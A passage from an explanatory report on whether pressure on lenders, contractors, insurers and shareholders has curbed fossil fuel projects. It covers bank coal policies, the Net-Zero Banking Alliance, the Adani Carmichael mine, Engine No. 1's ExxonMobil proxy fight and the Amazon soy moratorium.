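It also mattered that many banks left together. Green and Vallee contrast coal with Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain businesses, such as payday lenders. Only a few banks were involved, and the businesses they dropped found other banks. Green and Vallee also cite a study of earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, the practice that had set off the Swarthmore campaign. The study found that banks with these policies kept lending to companies that used the practice.

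No comparable group of banks has left oil and gas. Terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid for shipping, are part of the fastest-growing area of the business. Only five of the 65 largest banks exclude new export terminals, and those five may still finance the companies that own them. The terminals suit lenders because their owners sign buyers to contracts of 15 to 20 years in advance, which makes the income predictable. Venture Global, an American LNG exporter, raised $4.5 billion from banks in 2024 and $32.9 billion in 2025. Banks are also financing gas power stations to supply AI data centres.

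### The political reaction

In 2021 banks and insurers formed separate alliances under the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending or insurance down to net zero by 2050. Any remaining emissions would have to be balanced by removing carbon from the air. The bankers' alliance peaked at 140 members in 2024.

Republican state governments objected. In 2021 Texas ordered its state funds to drop financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and the next year a Texas official named ten, including BlackRock, BNP Paribas and UBS. West Virginia barred five firms from state banking contracts on similar grounds, including JPMorgan Chase, which campaigners ranked as the world's biggest fossil fuel lender. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general began investigating six large American banks over their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

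Their legal argument came from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A bank can generally decide on its own to refuse coal companies, but banks that agree to refuse them risk a lawsuit. This is a problem for campaigners, who need many banks to refuse at once so that coal companies can't simply turn to other banks.

Insurers withdrew first. Munich Re left their climate alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members asking whether they were breaking the law, and most of the largest left within weeks. The alliance closed in April 2024. That November, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. The firms denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the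 case go ahead.

The six largest American banks left the bankers' alliance around the turn of 2025, as Donald Trump prepared to return to office. Six Canadian and three Japanese banks had followed by March, according to *Net growth via more coal power* (Oplas, 2025), a newspaper column that welcomed the departures. On 3 October 2025 the remaining 120 members voted to end the alliance's operations and leave only a set of guidelines.

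Baron and Diermeier's model helps explain why banks gave in so easily. The high-street bank in the earlier example gave up $10 million of coal profit to avoid a campaign it expected to cost $16 million. Suppose a state then threatens to take away business worth $12 million from any bank that refuses coal. Giving up coal now costs $22 million, more than the campaign, so the bank goes back to lending. Lenders earned about $2.9 billion from fossil fuel work in 2025, less than the $3.7 billion they made from climate-related deals, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026). For the largest banks, the profit on coal alone may therefore have mattered less than the fear of losing state contracts or being sued.

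### Did other lenders fill the gap?

The annual totals from Banking on Climate Chaos show how little the rise and fall of the alliances explains.

| Year | Fossil fuel financing by the 65 largest banks | What happened to the alliances |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $906 billion | Banks and insurers form them |
| 2022 | $804 billion | State officials investigate six American banks |
| 2023 | $727 billion | Most of the largest insurers leave |
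| 2024 | $843 billion | The insurers' alliance closes; the bankers' alliance reaches its peak |
| 2025 | $906 billion | The bankers' alliance closes |

Financing fell by a fifth between 2021 and 2023, but oil and gas companies made record profits in 2022, so they had less need to borrow. Financing then rose 16 percent in 2024, when the bankers' alliance had more members than ever. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite research by Sastry and colleagues that found limited evidence that banks changed their lending after joining. Prices in the United States rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so $906 billion was worth less in 2025 than in 2021.

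The end of the alliance may still have had some effect. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Royal Bank of Canada weakened or dropped their fossil fuel policies in 2025, and all three increased their financing that year. But Bank of Montreal, which had also left the alliance, cut its financing by $3.9 billion, more than any other bank in the ranking.

In 2025, 26 of the 65 banks reduced their fossil fuel financing by about $28 billion in total, while the other 39 increased theirs by about $92 billion. Many of the cuts were in Europe, where BNP Paribas reduced its financing by 28 percent and the French bank La Banque Postale ended it completely. American, Japanese and Chinese banks made most of the largest increases. The industry as a whole did not run short of money, though these totals can't show that JPMorgan took over the loans BNP Paribas gave up.

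Shadow banks, which lend without being banks, can also replace some of the loans that banks withdraw. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2023) studied how lenders responded to cap-and-trade policy. Private companies with high emissions got shorter bank loans at higher interest rates, and more of their money came from shadow banks. Companies listed on the stock market were hardly affected. So small private companies were the most likely to lose their banks, and even they could often borrow some money at a higher cost.

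Coal lending also rose in 2025. The largest banks gave 77 percent more to companies expanding coal mines and 40 percent more to those expanding coal power, and Chinese companies received over four-fifths of the money. Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, so the increase doesn't contradict their findings. About 86 percent of Chinese banks' fossil fuel financing went to Chinese companies, so the increase also isn't evidence that Chinese banks took on companies Western banks had dropped. But it does mean that much of the world's coal industry borrows from banks that Western campaigners have little influence over. Chinese banks have also helped finance LNG projects in the United States.

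By 2026, 12 of the 15 North American banks in the ranking had no meaningful fossil fuel policy left, the campaigners told Common Dreams. Diogo Silva of BankTrack, one of the groups behind the ranking, called for "binding rules" to replace voluntary pledges. The campaigners now want lawmakers and regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, China, Britain and the European Union, whose banks provide 87 percent of the fossil fuel financing, to require banks to phase out that financing.

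## Did cutting off contractors, lenders and insurers stop the Adani coal mine?

The Carmichael mine in Queensland, Australia, is a good test of pressure on suppliers, because campaigners pressed almost every kind of company a new mine needs. In 2010 the Adani Group, the Indian conglomerate of the billionaire Gautam Adani, announced a mine that would produce 60 million tonnes of coal a year for power stations. The site is in the Galilee Basin, an inland region where nobody had mined coal before, so Adani also needed 388 kilometres of new railway to carry the coal to Abbot Point, a port beside the Great Barrier Reef that it planned to expand. *Fossil Fuel Foes* (Hannam and Smith, 2017) put the cost at $12.7 billion.

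Market Forces, an Australian group that campaigns against fossil fuel finance, reasoned that Adani could not build the railway without specialist engineers and contractors. The wider Stop Adani campaign held hundreds of rallies and other actions aimed at 145 companies.

### The courts and the public loan

Opponents also went to court. The federal government approved the mine in July 2014, but in August 2015 the Federal Court set the approval aside because the environment minister had not properly considered two threatened reptiles, the yakka skink and the ornamental snake. The minister approved the mine again two months later. The Australian Conservation Foundation then argued that he should have considered the emissions from burning the coal. The government argued that customers would burn other coal if Carmichael never opened, and the foundation lost. Some of the Wangan and Jagalingou people,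 the traditional owners of the land, challenged the mine several times and also lost.

The foundation had more success challenging the mine's water pipeline. In May 2021 the court ordered the government to reconsider the pipeline, but by then Adani had been building the mine for nearly two years. The legal cases and the long fight over permits help explain why the mine was late, but not why it shrank, because no court ordered Adani to build a smaller one.

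Adani had hoped to borrow $690 million for the railway from a federal development fund, but Queensland's government vetoed the loan in December 2017. The following week Adani and Downer, its main mining contractor, cancelled a $1.5 billion contract by mutual agreement, and Adani said it would finance the project itself. Hannam and Smith blamed the loss of Downer largely on the lack of government money. The veto was a political decision, but Adani probably needed public money so badly because many banks had already turned it down.

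### Counting the refusals

Market Forces asked companies whether they would work on the mine and published two lists, one of companies that refused and one of companies that were involved or would not say. The list of refusals had 60 names in January 2020 (Rohwer-Kahlmann, 2020, *Siemens chooses profits over environment*) and has since grown to 113 (Market Forces, *The Adani List*).

About 70 of the 113 entries quote a company refusing to be involved in the mine, its railway or its port. Most of the others quote only a general policy on coal. Four financial companies are listed on the basis of news reports, and Commonwealth Bank had said only that it would not be asked for the money. Downer is also listed, although it and Adani agreed to cancel their contract.

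Even a company that clearly refused to take part may not have lost any business. General Electric said it was not involved and had no plans to be, but it may have had no work to give up. Withdrawals by companies that already had work are better evidence that the campaign had an effect.

By 2015 several international banks had ruled out financing the mine or its port, including Deutsche Bank, Barclays, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale. National Australia Bank did the same that September. Standard Chartered, which had been advising Adani, ended its role by mutual agreement. Four large Chinese banks, including Bank of China, also confirmed they would not lend. State Bank of India had agreed in principle in 2014 to lend $1 billion, according to ThePrint, and it never ruled the loan out. Euromoney's *Banks hit by ‘fraud’ complaint to SEC over Adani SLB coal links* describes protests that spread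 from Adani to its financiers, including one at State Bank of India's London office.

Among the engineering firms, Aurecon said it would leave the port once it finished its current work and take on no other Adani project. Cardno said Adani had been controversial with Cardno's staff and other customers, which suggests that the pressure came from inside the company as well as from protesters. Greyhound, the bus company, declined to carry railway workers after March 2020. AECOM is a weaker example, because it finished its railway design and handed it over. In September 2018 it was trying to recover almost A$17 million that it said Adani owed.

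The campaign against insurers relied on invoices that an employee at Adani's insurance broker, Marsh & McLennan, leaked to the Sydney Morning Herald. The invoices named the companies that had covered the project. When Bloomberg followed up in June 2020, Liberty Mutual, HDI and AXA said they had no active policies for the mine and would not insure it in future (Claims Journal, 2020).

According to Market Forces, Adani had turned to Lloyd's of London in late 2019. Lloyd's is a market where many insurers each take part of a large risk, so campaigners had to persuade them one by one. Hiscox ruled out insuring the mine in March 2021. Apollo and Ascot said they would let their policies expire that September, and Market Forces announced refusals by RSA and Conduit Re in November. But Adani's first coal was ready for export in December. Adani has never named its insurers, though it said in 2020 that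 it had all the cover it required.

| What Adani needed | Who refused or left | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Deutsche Bank, Barclays, Bank of China and others | The Adani Group itself |
| A company to run the trains | Genesee & Wyoming | Bowen Rail, which Adani set up |
| Buses for workers | Greyhound | Go West |
| Insurance | AXA, HDI, Liberty Mutual and others | Insurers at Lloyd's of London |
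| Railway signals | Nobody | Siemens |

### Why Siemens stayed

Siemens, the German engineering company, signed a contract on 10 December 2019 to supply signals for the mine's railway. Miller (2020), in *Investors criticise Siemens over Adani contract*, valued the contract at €18 million, a tiny sum for a company with 385,000 employees. Protesters targeted Siemens' Australian offices and locked themselves to the stage at a rail industry dinner, according to Rail Express' *Siemens commits to Adani project*. Greta Thunberg urged Siemens to pull out while bushfires were burning across Australia. Siemens' chief executive, Joe Kaeser, held a special meeting and announced on 12 January 2020 that the company would keep the contract.

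His reasons were mostly about the contract. Kaeser (2020), in *Joe Kaeser on Adani Carmichael project*, wrote that there was no responsible way out of it and that customers had to be able to rely on Siemens. He added that competitors had wanted the work, so the mine would go ahead anyway, and that the governments, the courts and the Wangan and Jagalingou had approved the project. The Wangan and Jagalingou's approval was in dispute. A majority at a 2017 meeting had accepted Adani's offer, but some members said Adani had paid people to attend, and five of the group's twelve representatives challenged the deal in court.

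Siemens had secured the right to pull out if Adani broke its environmental obligations, and it promised a new committee, with outside members, that could stop harmful projects. Kaeser invited the German climate activist Luisa Neubauer to join, but she declined and called his decision to back the project an "inexcusable mistake", as DW's *Activists outraged as Siemens backs Australian coal project* reported.

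Kaeser admitted that Siemens should have been wiser beforehand. In February he told reporters that it might have stayed out if it had known about the opposition to coal in the region (Iannucci, 2020, *Siemens perturbed by Adani protestors*). If he meant it, campaigners might have won by getting his attention a few weeks earlier. Siemens would have lost only the profit on a small order if it had conceded before signing. After signing, it would also have had to pay damages and would have lost some of its reputation for keeping its word. Aurecon, Greyhound, Apollo and Ascot could all leave when their existing work or cover ended, which is much cheaper than breaking a contract.

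### A sixth of the size

In 2018 Adani cut the mine's planned output from 60 million to 10 million tonnes a year and replaced the proposed 388-kilometre railway with a 200-kilometre line that would join an existing one. Construction started in June 2019, and the first shipment was ready on 29 December 2021, eleven years after Adani announced the mine.

According to Market Forces' *Adani Coal Investors Exposed*, the banks' refusals to lend forced Adani to pay for the mine and railway itself. But large investors kept investing in the parent companies and the port. In February 2023, Fortune's *ESG markets shudder as Adani Group credit arrangements suggest inadvertent financing* reported that lenders to other parts of the group may have indirectly financed its heavy polluters. A bank that refused to lend to the Carmichael project could therefore still help pay for it by lending elsewhere in the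 group.

The mine has had mixed results recently. The company that runs it lost A$340.6 million on revenue of A$963.5 million in the year to March 2026, according to *Pendapatan Rp12 Triliun, Pajak Nol* (2026), an Indonesian news report based on The Guardian's analysis of its accounts. Independent Australia's *Billions in profits, silence on tax* put the company's income for the previous year at A$1.27 billion. An Adani executive blamed larger mining losses on operating "constraints" at Carmichael, according to The Telegraph India's *Adani Enterprises posts first loss in 17 quarters amid rising costs pressure*. Argus Media's *Adani raises coal output at Australia’s Carmichael mine* (2026) reported that output and sales in April to June 2026 were higher than a year earlier.

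The mine may still be a good investment for the Adani Group despite these losses. Independent Australia, which is critical of the company, reports that the mining subsidiary owes the group billions of dollars and sends its profits to India as debt payments. Adani says it follows Australian tax and accounting rules.

Adani also plans to expand the mine. Queensland had refused the company a loan in 2017, but in August 2025 the state's conservative government dropped a court case over unpaid royalties, the fees a miner pays the state for its coal. In return, Adani promised to spend A$50 million on the expansion, according to The Point's *What did Adani get for the money it gave*, an opinion piece from a think tank that has long opposed public support for the project. A former treasurer valued the state's claim at A$500 million or more.

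### Would the mine have shrunk anyway?

Stop Adani failed to prevent the mine, which was its aim, but the reduction in the mine's size may still have kept a lot of coal in the ground. Burning a tonne of this kind of coal releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so producing 50 million fewer tonnes of coal a year would cut emissions by about 100 million tonnes. For comparison, Australia emitted about 550 million tonnes in 2017. If other mines made up four-fifths of the missing coal, the saving would fall to 20 million tonnes a year, which is still a good result for one campaign.

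This calculation assumes that Adani would otherwise have built the mine it announced, which there is reason to doubt. In November 2014 an analyst estimated that the mine needed a coal price of $100 to $110 a tonne. The price in 2015 was about $60, so banks had good reason to refuse loans even if they didn't care about the climate. A commentator in ThePrint later argued that the mine would lose around $220 million a year.

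But low prices cannot be the whole explanation. Coal reached $115 a tonne in 2018, the year Adani shrank the mine, and $170 in May 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed energy prices up again in 2022. If price had been the only obstacle, Adani should have returned to something like its first plan. The A$50 million it promised in 2025 is less than 1 percent of that plan's cost. Adani may also have doubted that prices would stay high for the decades a mine has to be profitable.

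The refused public loan would have covered only about 5 percent of the original cost, so it cannot account for most of the gap in funding. Private lenders' refusals probably mattered more. Adani replaced its insurers, its bus company and its train operator, but it found no replacement for the banks, so it financed the mine itself and built only what it was willing to pay for alone. We can't determine from one mine how much of the banks' reluctance came from protesters and how much from the coal price. Green and Vallee's comparison of many coal companies suggests that bank policies reduce borrowing even when the companies face similar markets, so the campaign was probably partly responsible for the funding gap.

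The same tactic would be more likely to stop a company without a rich parent. It might also have stopped the Adani mine if banks had refused to lend to any company in the Adani group.

### The 2019 election

In April 2019, a month before the federal election, Bob Brown, a former leader of the Australian Greens, led a convoy to Queensland to protest against the mine. The conservative government, which supported the mine, won, and Queensland voters swung away from progressive parties. Some people blame the convoy for part of that swing. Adani started building the month after the election.

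The claim is plausible, because people in the region wanted the jobs the mine would bring. Adani had promised 10,000, although its own economist told a court to expect 1,464. *Pendapatan Rp12 Triliun, Pajak Nol* puts direct jobs for Queenslanders at just over 1,400 last year. A poll by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the mine, found 44 percent of respondents opposed and 30 percent in favour. But a party can still win seats by supporting a project that is unpopular overall, in towns where people hope to work on it.

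The size of the effect is unknown, because voters were also choosing between parties on tax, health and other issues. The convoy was a political protest, separate from the pressure on suppliers, and campaigners could have asked AXA to drop its policy without sending a convoy through mining towns. Still, the election result may have made it harder to win over companies. Matthew Canavan, the resources minister, wrote to Kaeser in December 2019 that Australians had "clearly voted to support Adani". Kaeser quoted the letter the next month when explaining why Siemens was staying with the project.

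## Did electing new directors change ExxonMobil?

Gautam Adani's family controls the Adani Group, so outsiders could not vote out its managers. ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, has a very large number of shareholders, and in 2021 the small investment firm Engine No. 1 persuaded enough of them to replace three of ExxonMobil's directors.

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which oversees its strategy and hires its chief executive. Most vote by returning a proxy card, a form that authorises someone else to cast their votes at the annual meeting. The board usually nominates one person for each seat, so its candidates almost always win. In a proxy fight, a shareholder nominates rival candidates, sends out a separate card and asks other shareholders to return it instead of the board's. Exxon's board had 12 seats in 2021, and the 12 candidates with the most votes would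 fill them.

### A vote about money

The investment fund Engine No. 1 opened in December 2020 with about $250 million and bought roughly 0.02 percent of Exxon for $40 million. Its argument was mostly financial. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021), a New York University teaching case, reports that Exxon's market value had halved since 2010, while its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion. By the fund's figures, Exxon was investing in oil that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, while its competitors needed $47 to $60. If climate laws reduced demand and the price fell to $60, Exxon would lose money on that oil while its competitors could still cover their costs. None of Exxon's independent directors had worked in the energy industry.

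Herbst-Bayliss (2021) reported in *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon with just $12.5 million* that the fund, Engine No. 1, spent less than half its original budget. Exxon planned to spend $35 million more than it usually did on a shareholder meeting. The fund's $40 million stake had to gain 31 percent to cover the cost of the campaign, and by the end of June it had returned 20 percent after fees. A fund this small rarely has a financial reason to start a proxy fight, because it pays the whole cost and shares any benefit with all the other owners.

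The California teachers' pension fund, which owned over $300 million of Exxon shares, backed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates on the day they were announced. The main California public employees' fund and New York State's fund later did the same. But the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run the largest index funds, mattered most. They controlled about 21 percent of the shares and, because many owners did not vote, nearly 30 percent of the votes cast. From 2015 to 2019 BlackRock and Vanguard had supported fewer than 5 percent of resolutions on environmental and social issues.

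| Engine No. 1's candidate | Background | Votes | Index fund managers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Ran renewable fuels at the Finnish refiner Neste | 1,511 million | All three |
| Gregory Goff | Ran an American oil refiner | 1,426 million | BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Alexander Karsner | Former energy official and investor | 1,218 million | BlackRock, State Street |
| Anders Runevad | Ran the wind turbine maker Vestas | 295 million | None |

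Runevad was the only one of Engine No. 1's four nominees to lose. Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, calculate that Karsner beat the losing candidate with the most votes, Exxon's nominee Douglas Oberhelman, by 73 million votes, or 1.7 percent of all shares. BlackRock held 283 million shares, so Karsner would have lost without its votes.

BlackRock said it voted out of concern for Exxon's "long-term financial performance and competitiveness". ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, thought the fund's core argument was about operating performance. The results of three climate resolutions at the same meeting also suggest that investors cared most about how the board was managing risk. A proposal to audit Exxon's environmental spending for greenwashing won 5.4 percent of the vote, while requests for reports on how Exxon would fare if the world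 cut emissions and on its climate lobbying won 49.4 percent and 64.2 percent. But investors were not voting only for oil experience, since Hietala, who came first, was best known for making renewable diesel profitable.

### What the fund asked for and what followed

In December 2020 Engine No. 1 asked Exxon to appoint directors with energy experience, approve only projects that would be profitable at lower oil prices, and tie managers' pay more closely to shareholders' interests. It also wanted Exxon to invest more in clean energy and commit to emission targets, but it did not ask the company to pump less oil. Engine No. 1 (2021) repeated that it was not asking for this in a letter to shareholders a week before the vote, quoting an adviser's remark that "the staunchest environmentalists might prefer" to see the company wound down.

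| | Around the time of the vote | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output | About 3.7 million barrels a day | 4.5 million, with about 5 million planned for 2027 |
| Planned capital spending | About $25 billion a year | $28 billion to $30 billion in 2027 |
| Oil price needed to break even | $87, by the fund's figures | Under $35 in Exxon's two main growth areas |
| Planned low-carbon investment | $3 billion over five years | $20 billion over six years |

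The plans for 2027 come from ExxonMobil, which assumes that tankers will be able to use the Strait of Hormuz freely all year. The 2026 output and break-even price come from Freedom Bunker's *ExxonMobil Forecasts 10% Output Increase, Reaffirms 2030 Earnings And Cash Flow Targets* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

Much of the growth in output came from one purchase. In October 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale oil producer, for about $60 billion in new Exxon shares. *The Revolution That Wasn't*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the three new directors "rolled over". A spokesman for the fund defended the purchase, saying, "We need oil and gas in the short-term". Pioneer was already producing about 700,000 barrels a day, so around half of Exxon's growth from 3.7 million to 5 million barrels a day would come from existing wells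 that changed owners. Other projects add new supply, such as Longtail, a $12.5 billion gas and condensate (light oil) project off Guyana that Exxon approved in late 2026 and that should start in 2030.

The fund demanded a lower break-even price, not less oil, even if Exxon met the demand by rejecting some expensive projects. If climate laws pushed the price of oil down to $50 a barrel, a company that needed $87 to break even would have to leave its oil in the ground, but a company that needed $35 could keep pumping at a profit. A lower break-even price therefore protects shareholders against climate laws, and may also mean that more of Exxon's oil gets burned.

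Exxon did increase its low-carbon plans. During the fight it proposed a $100 billion carbon capture project, which Engine No. 1 called "vaporware" because it had no funding and relied on a carbon tax that did not exist. By December 2024 Exxon planned to spend $30 billion on lower-emission projects by 2030. A year later it cut that to $20 billion, according to AFP's *ExxonMobil slows low-carbon investment push through 2030* (2025), and said the spending would depend on supportive government policy. At the same time it raised its 2030 output goal to 5.5 million barrels a day, as ESG Post's *ExxonMobil cuts lower-carbon investment to $20bn through 2030* reported.

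The smaller figure, $20 billion, is still several times the $3 billion planned before the vote. But the $3 billion covered only hydrogen and carbon capture, so part of the increase may come from counting a wider range of projects. About 60 percent of the $20 billion is for cutting other companies' emissions, according to JPT's *Exxon Eases Up on Low Carbon Push*.

In 2021 Exxon also announced plans to cut its emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output, by 20 to 30 percent across the company from 2016 levels by 2030. In December 2025 it expected to meet all its company-wide intensity plans in 2026, four years early (ExxonMobil 2025). But if an oil company cuts its emissions per barrel by 25 percent while raising output by 35 percent, roughly the rise from 3.7 million to 5 million barrels, its own emissions stay about the same (0.75 × 1.35 = 1.01) and its customers burn 35 percent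 more fuel. Before the vote, Engine No. 1 had complained that Exxon's targets left out about 90 percent of its emissions, mainly those from burning its products, and the 2030 plans leave those out too.

### The oil price

Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, averaged about $42 a barrel in 2020 and about $100 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Exxon's profits and share price would have risen sharply whoever sat on its board. Reuters' *Exxon Mobil’s megadeal to test climate-aware shareholders* reported that the shares more than doubled between early 2021 and the Pioneer deal.

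Analysts disagreed about how much credit the campaign deserved for even the early gains. In May 2021 ISS thought the fund could claim part of the credit for the recovery in Exxon's shares, because the board had acted decisively only after the campaign began. *Engine No. 1 Is All Talk, No Strategy for ExxonMobil* (2021), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, cites the accounting professor Hemang Desai's view that the campaign had not lifted the share price. Exxon had announced in November 2020, before Engine No. 1 opened, that it would cut capital spending by $10 billion a year. So the fund did not prompt the cuts, though its campaign may have made Exxon stick to them for longer.

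Chevron, Exxon's closest American competitor, faced the same oil prices but no proxy fight. Less than two weeks after Exxon announced the Pioneer deal, Chevron agreed to buy the oil company Hess for $53 billion. One comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Exxon would have bought an oil producer with or without the new directors. The three new directors, on a board of twelve, could not have blocked the purchase by themselves anyway.

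Oil prices have since moved Exxon's profits a great deal again. The company earned $34.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $22.3 billion a year earlier, as war with Iran disrupted oil shipments (ExxonMobil, 2026). Brent crude averaged $124 a barrel in October 2026. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, says the improvements are not just a result of high prices, and points to $16.9 billion in cost savings since 2019. Cost savings are better evidence of good management than profits are, but this total starts two years before the new directors arrived.

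*The Illusion of Success* (Sharfman 2022), a law article, concludes that the campaign accomplished nothing, because the fund gave Exxon no roadmap for improving its performance or dealing with climate change. Sharfman (2023) contrasts the campaign with ordinary hedge fund campaigns, which many studies have found improve company performance. His criticism that the fund offered no roadmap is a little harsh, since it did tell Exxon to reject projects with high break-even prices. His case is stronger on clean energy, where the fund asked for "more significant investment" without naming an amount or a project, so it had no standard to hold Exxon to afterwards.

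### After the victory

Others saw the vote as a precedent. Oxford Law Blogs' *Battle for the Board* (2021) called it a defining moment because an investor with a tiny holding had used climate issues to win over the big fund managers. Ball and colleagues expected more such contests and advised companies to talk to their shareholders early. Exxon had added three directors during the fight, which suggests that boards can respond to the threat of a vote before it takes place.

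But large investors soon became less willing to vote for climate proposals. A resolution from Follow This, a Dutch climate shareholder group, asked Exxon for deeper emission cuts and won a little over a quarter of the votes in 2022 and about a tenth in 2023. BlackRock backed 47 percent of environmental and social resolutions in the year to June 2021 and about 4 percent in the year to June 2024. It said many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or made no economic sense. High oil profits also made it harder to argue that Exxon was failing its shareholders, and Republican officials were attacking fund managers for taking climate into account. Engine No. 1 did not continue its campaign either, and its founder, Chris James, told the Financial Times that he had never considered himself an activist investor.

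In January 2024 Exxon sued Follow This and Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, over another resolution on emissions. Companies normally asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to leave a proposal off the ballot, but Exxon went straight to a federal court in Texas. The two investors withdrew the resolution, but Exxon continued the suit. According to Majority Action (2024), a shareholder group that opposed the suit, Exxon asked the court to let it exclude similar proposals in future and to stop the two investors from talking to other shareholders about them. Arjuna then promised not to submit such a proposal again, which gave Exxon much of what it wanted without a ruling, and the judge dismissed the case that June.

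Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the California public employees' fund voted against directors in protest at Exxon's suit against its own shareholders. The directors still won an average of 95 percent of the votes that May, three years after the proxy fight, according to Net Zero Investor's *Exxon shareholders vote to back the board*.

### New rules for proposals

Most shareholder resolutions in the United States depend on Rule 14a-8, whose first version dates from 1942. It lets a qualifying shareholder put a proposal in the material the company sends out before its annual meeting, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay to contact the others.

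The SEC's staff used to tell companies whether it would object if they left out a shareholder proposal. It began to withdraw from this role in 2025 and stopped answering such requests in August 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the shareholder proposal rule, and leaving the matter to state law and company bylaws. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave it and has changed how companies and shareholders deal with each other in unintended ways. Public comments closed on 20 November. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the commissioners,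 all Republican appointees, to adopt the change and opponents to sue.

If they do, many shareholders would have to contact the other owners at their own expense, and a company could more easily outvote them. Suppose 45 million shares vote for a proposal and 30 million vote against it. The owners of another 25 million return the company's card, which does not list the proposal. At present, the company can't vote those 25 million shares on the proposal if its backers have contacted enough shareholders themselves, so the proposal wins. Under the new rule, the company could vote them against it, and the proposal would lose by 55 million to 45 million. Owners could prevent this by ticking a box on the card, but many won't read far enough to see it.

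State law would then matter more, and in 2026 Exxon asked its shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company. Goodwin (2026) argues in *Read the fine print* that Exxon opted out of the provisions its critics attack. Exxon cited research by Goodwin, a finance professor in Dallas, in its campaign for the move.

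Exxon has also made it easier for small shareholders to support the board. Under a programme that the SEC's staff cleared in September 2025, they can give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting. They can cancel the instruction or exempt contested elections from it. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* describes the programme as a way of weakening shareholders. Individuals own around 40 percent of Exxon, and most of those who vote support management, but many never vote. In 2021 about 28 percent of Exxon's shares were not voted. If one in sixteen of those shares had been voted as the board recommended, Karsner would have lost his seat to Oberhelman.

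## Do industry-wide promises hold? The soy and palm oil pledges

When campaigners win over one company, its competitors can take the business it gives up. A moratorium, an agreement among companies to stop a practice, is meant to prevent this by getting nearly all of them to stop together. In 2006 the main soy traders in Brazil agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. The agreement saved a lot of forest, but most of the traders left it in early 2026. Palm oil companies began making similar promises in about 2011. Forest clearing on Indonesian plantations collapsed soon afterwards, though probably for other reasons.

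### From McDonald's to the soy traders

Most soy ends up as animal feed, including feed for the chickens that fast-food chains buy. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of Amazon deforestation, and called on them to leave the region. Shoppers were far more familiar with McDonald's than with the traders. Under pressure from consumers, McDonald's and Walmart decided to stop using soy from cleared rainforest, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). Their decision put pressure on the traders, much as Home Depot's had on timber companies.

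In July 2006, two trade associations whose members bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. They renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

Under the moratorium, traders would not buy or finance soy grown on land cleared after July 2006. They later moved the cut-off date to July 2008 to match a change in Brazil's main forest law, the Forest Code. Land cleared after that date stayed off-limits permanently, whoever owned it, so a rancher who cleared forest for pasture could no longer count on selling the land to a soy farmer a few years later.

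Traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the checks together through the Soy Working Group. Every year the group had the soy fields mapped by satellite and compared the results with the government's deforestation maps. According to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, it covered municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy and looked for clearings larger than 25 hectares. In the 2018/19 season this covered 98 percent of the area growing soy. The group used a public land registry to identify each field's owner, visited some of the fields, and gave the traders a list of farms to avoid. A farmer on the list lost nearly every buyer at once, and no trader had to pay for its own tracking system.

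The ban was also fairly easy to obey. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 9.7 to 15 million hectares cleared before the cut-off date were available for soy. Soy output in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School.

The ban had one large gap. It applied only to the field where the soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields on the same farm. In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally since the ban began, while traders had excluded only 115 farms. They conclude that farmers were about five times as likely to break the Forest Code as the moratorium. This comparison makes the moratorium look slightly better than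 it was, since the code covers the whole farm and is easier to break.

### How much forest it saved

In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of new soy land in the Amazon came directly from forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent, although soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares. In the neighboring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply, Gibbs and colleagues found that between 11 and 23 percent of each year's new soy land replaced native vegetation.

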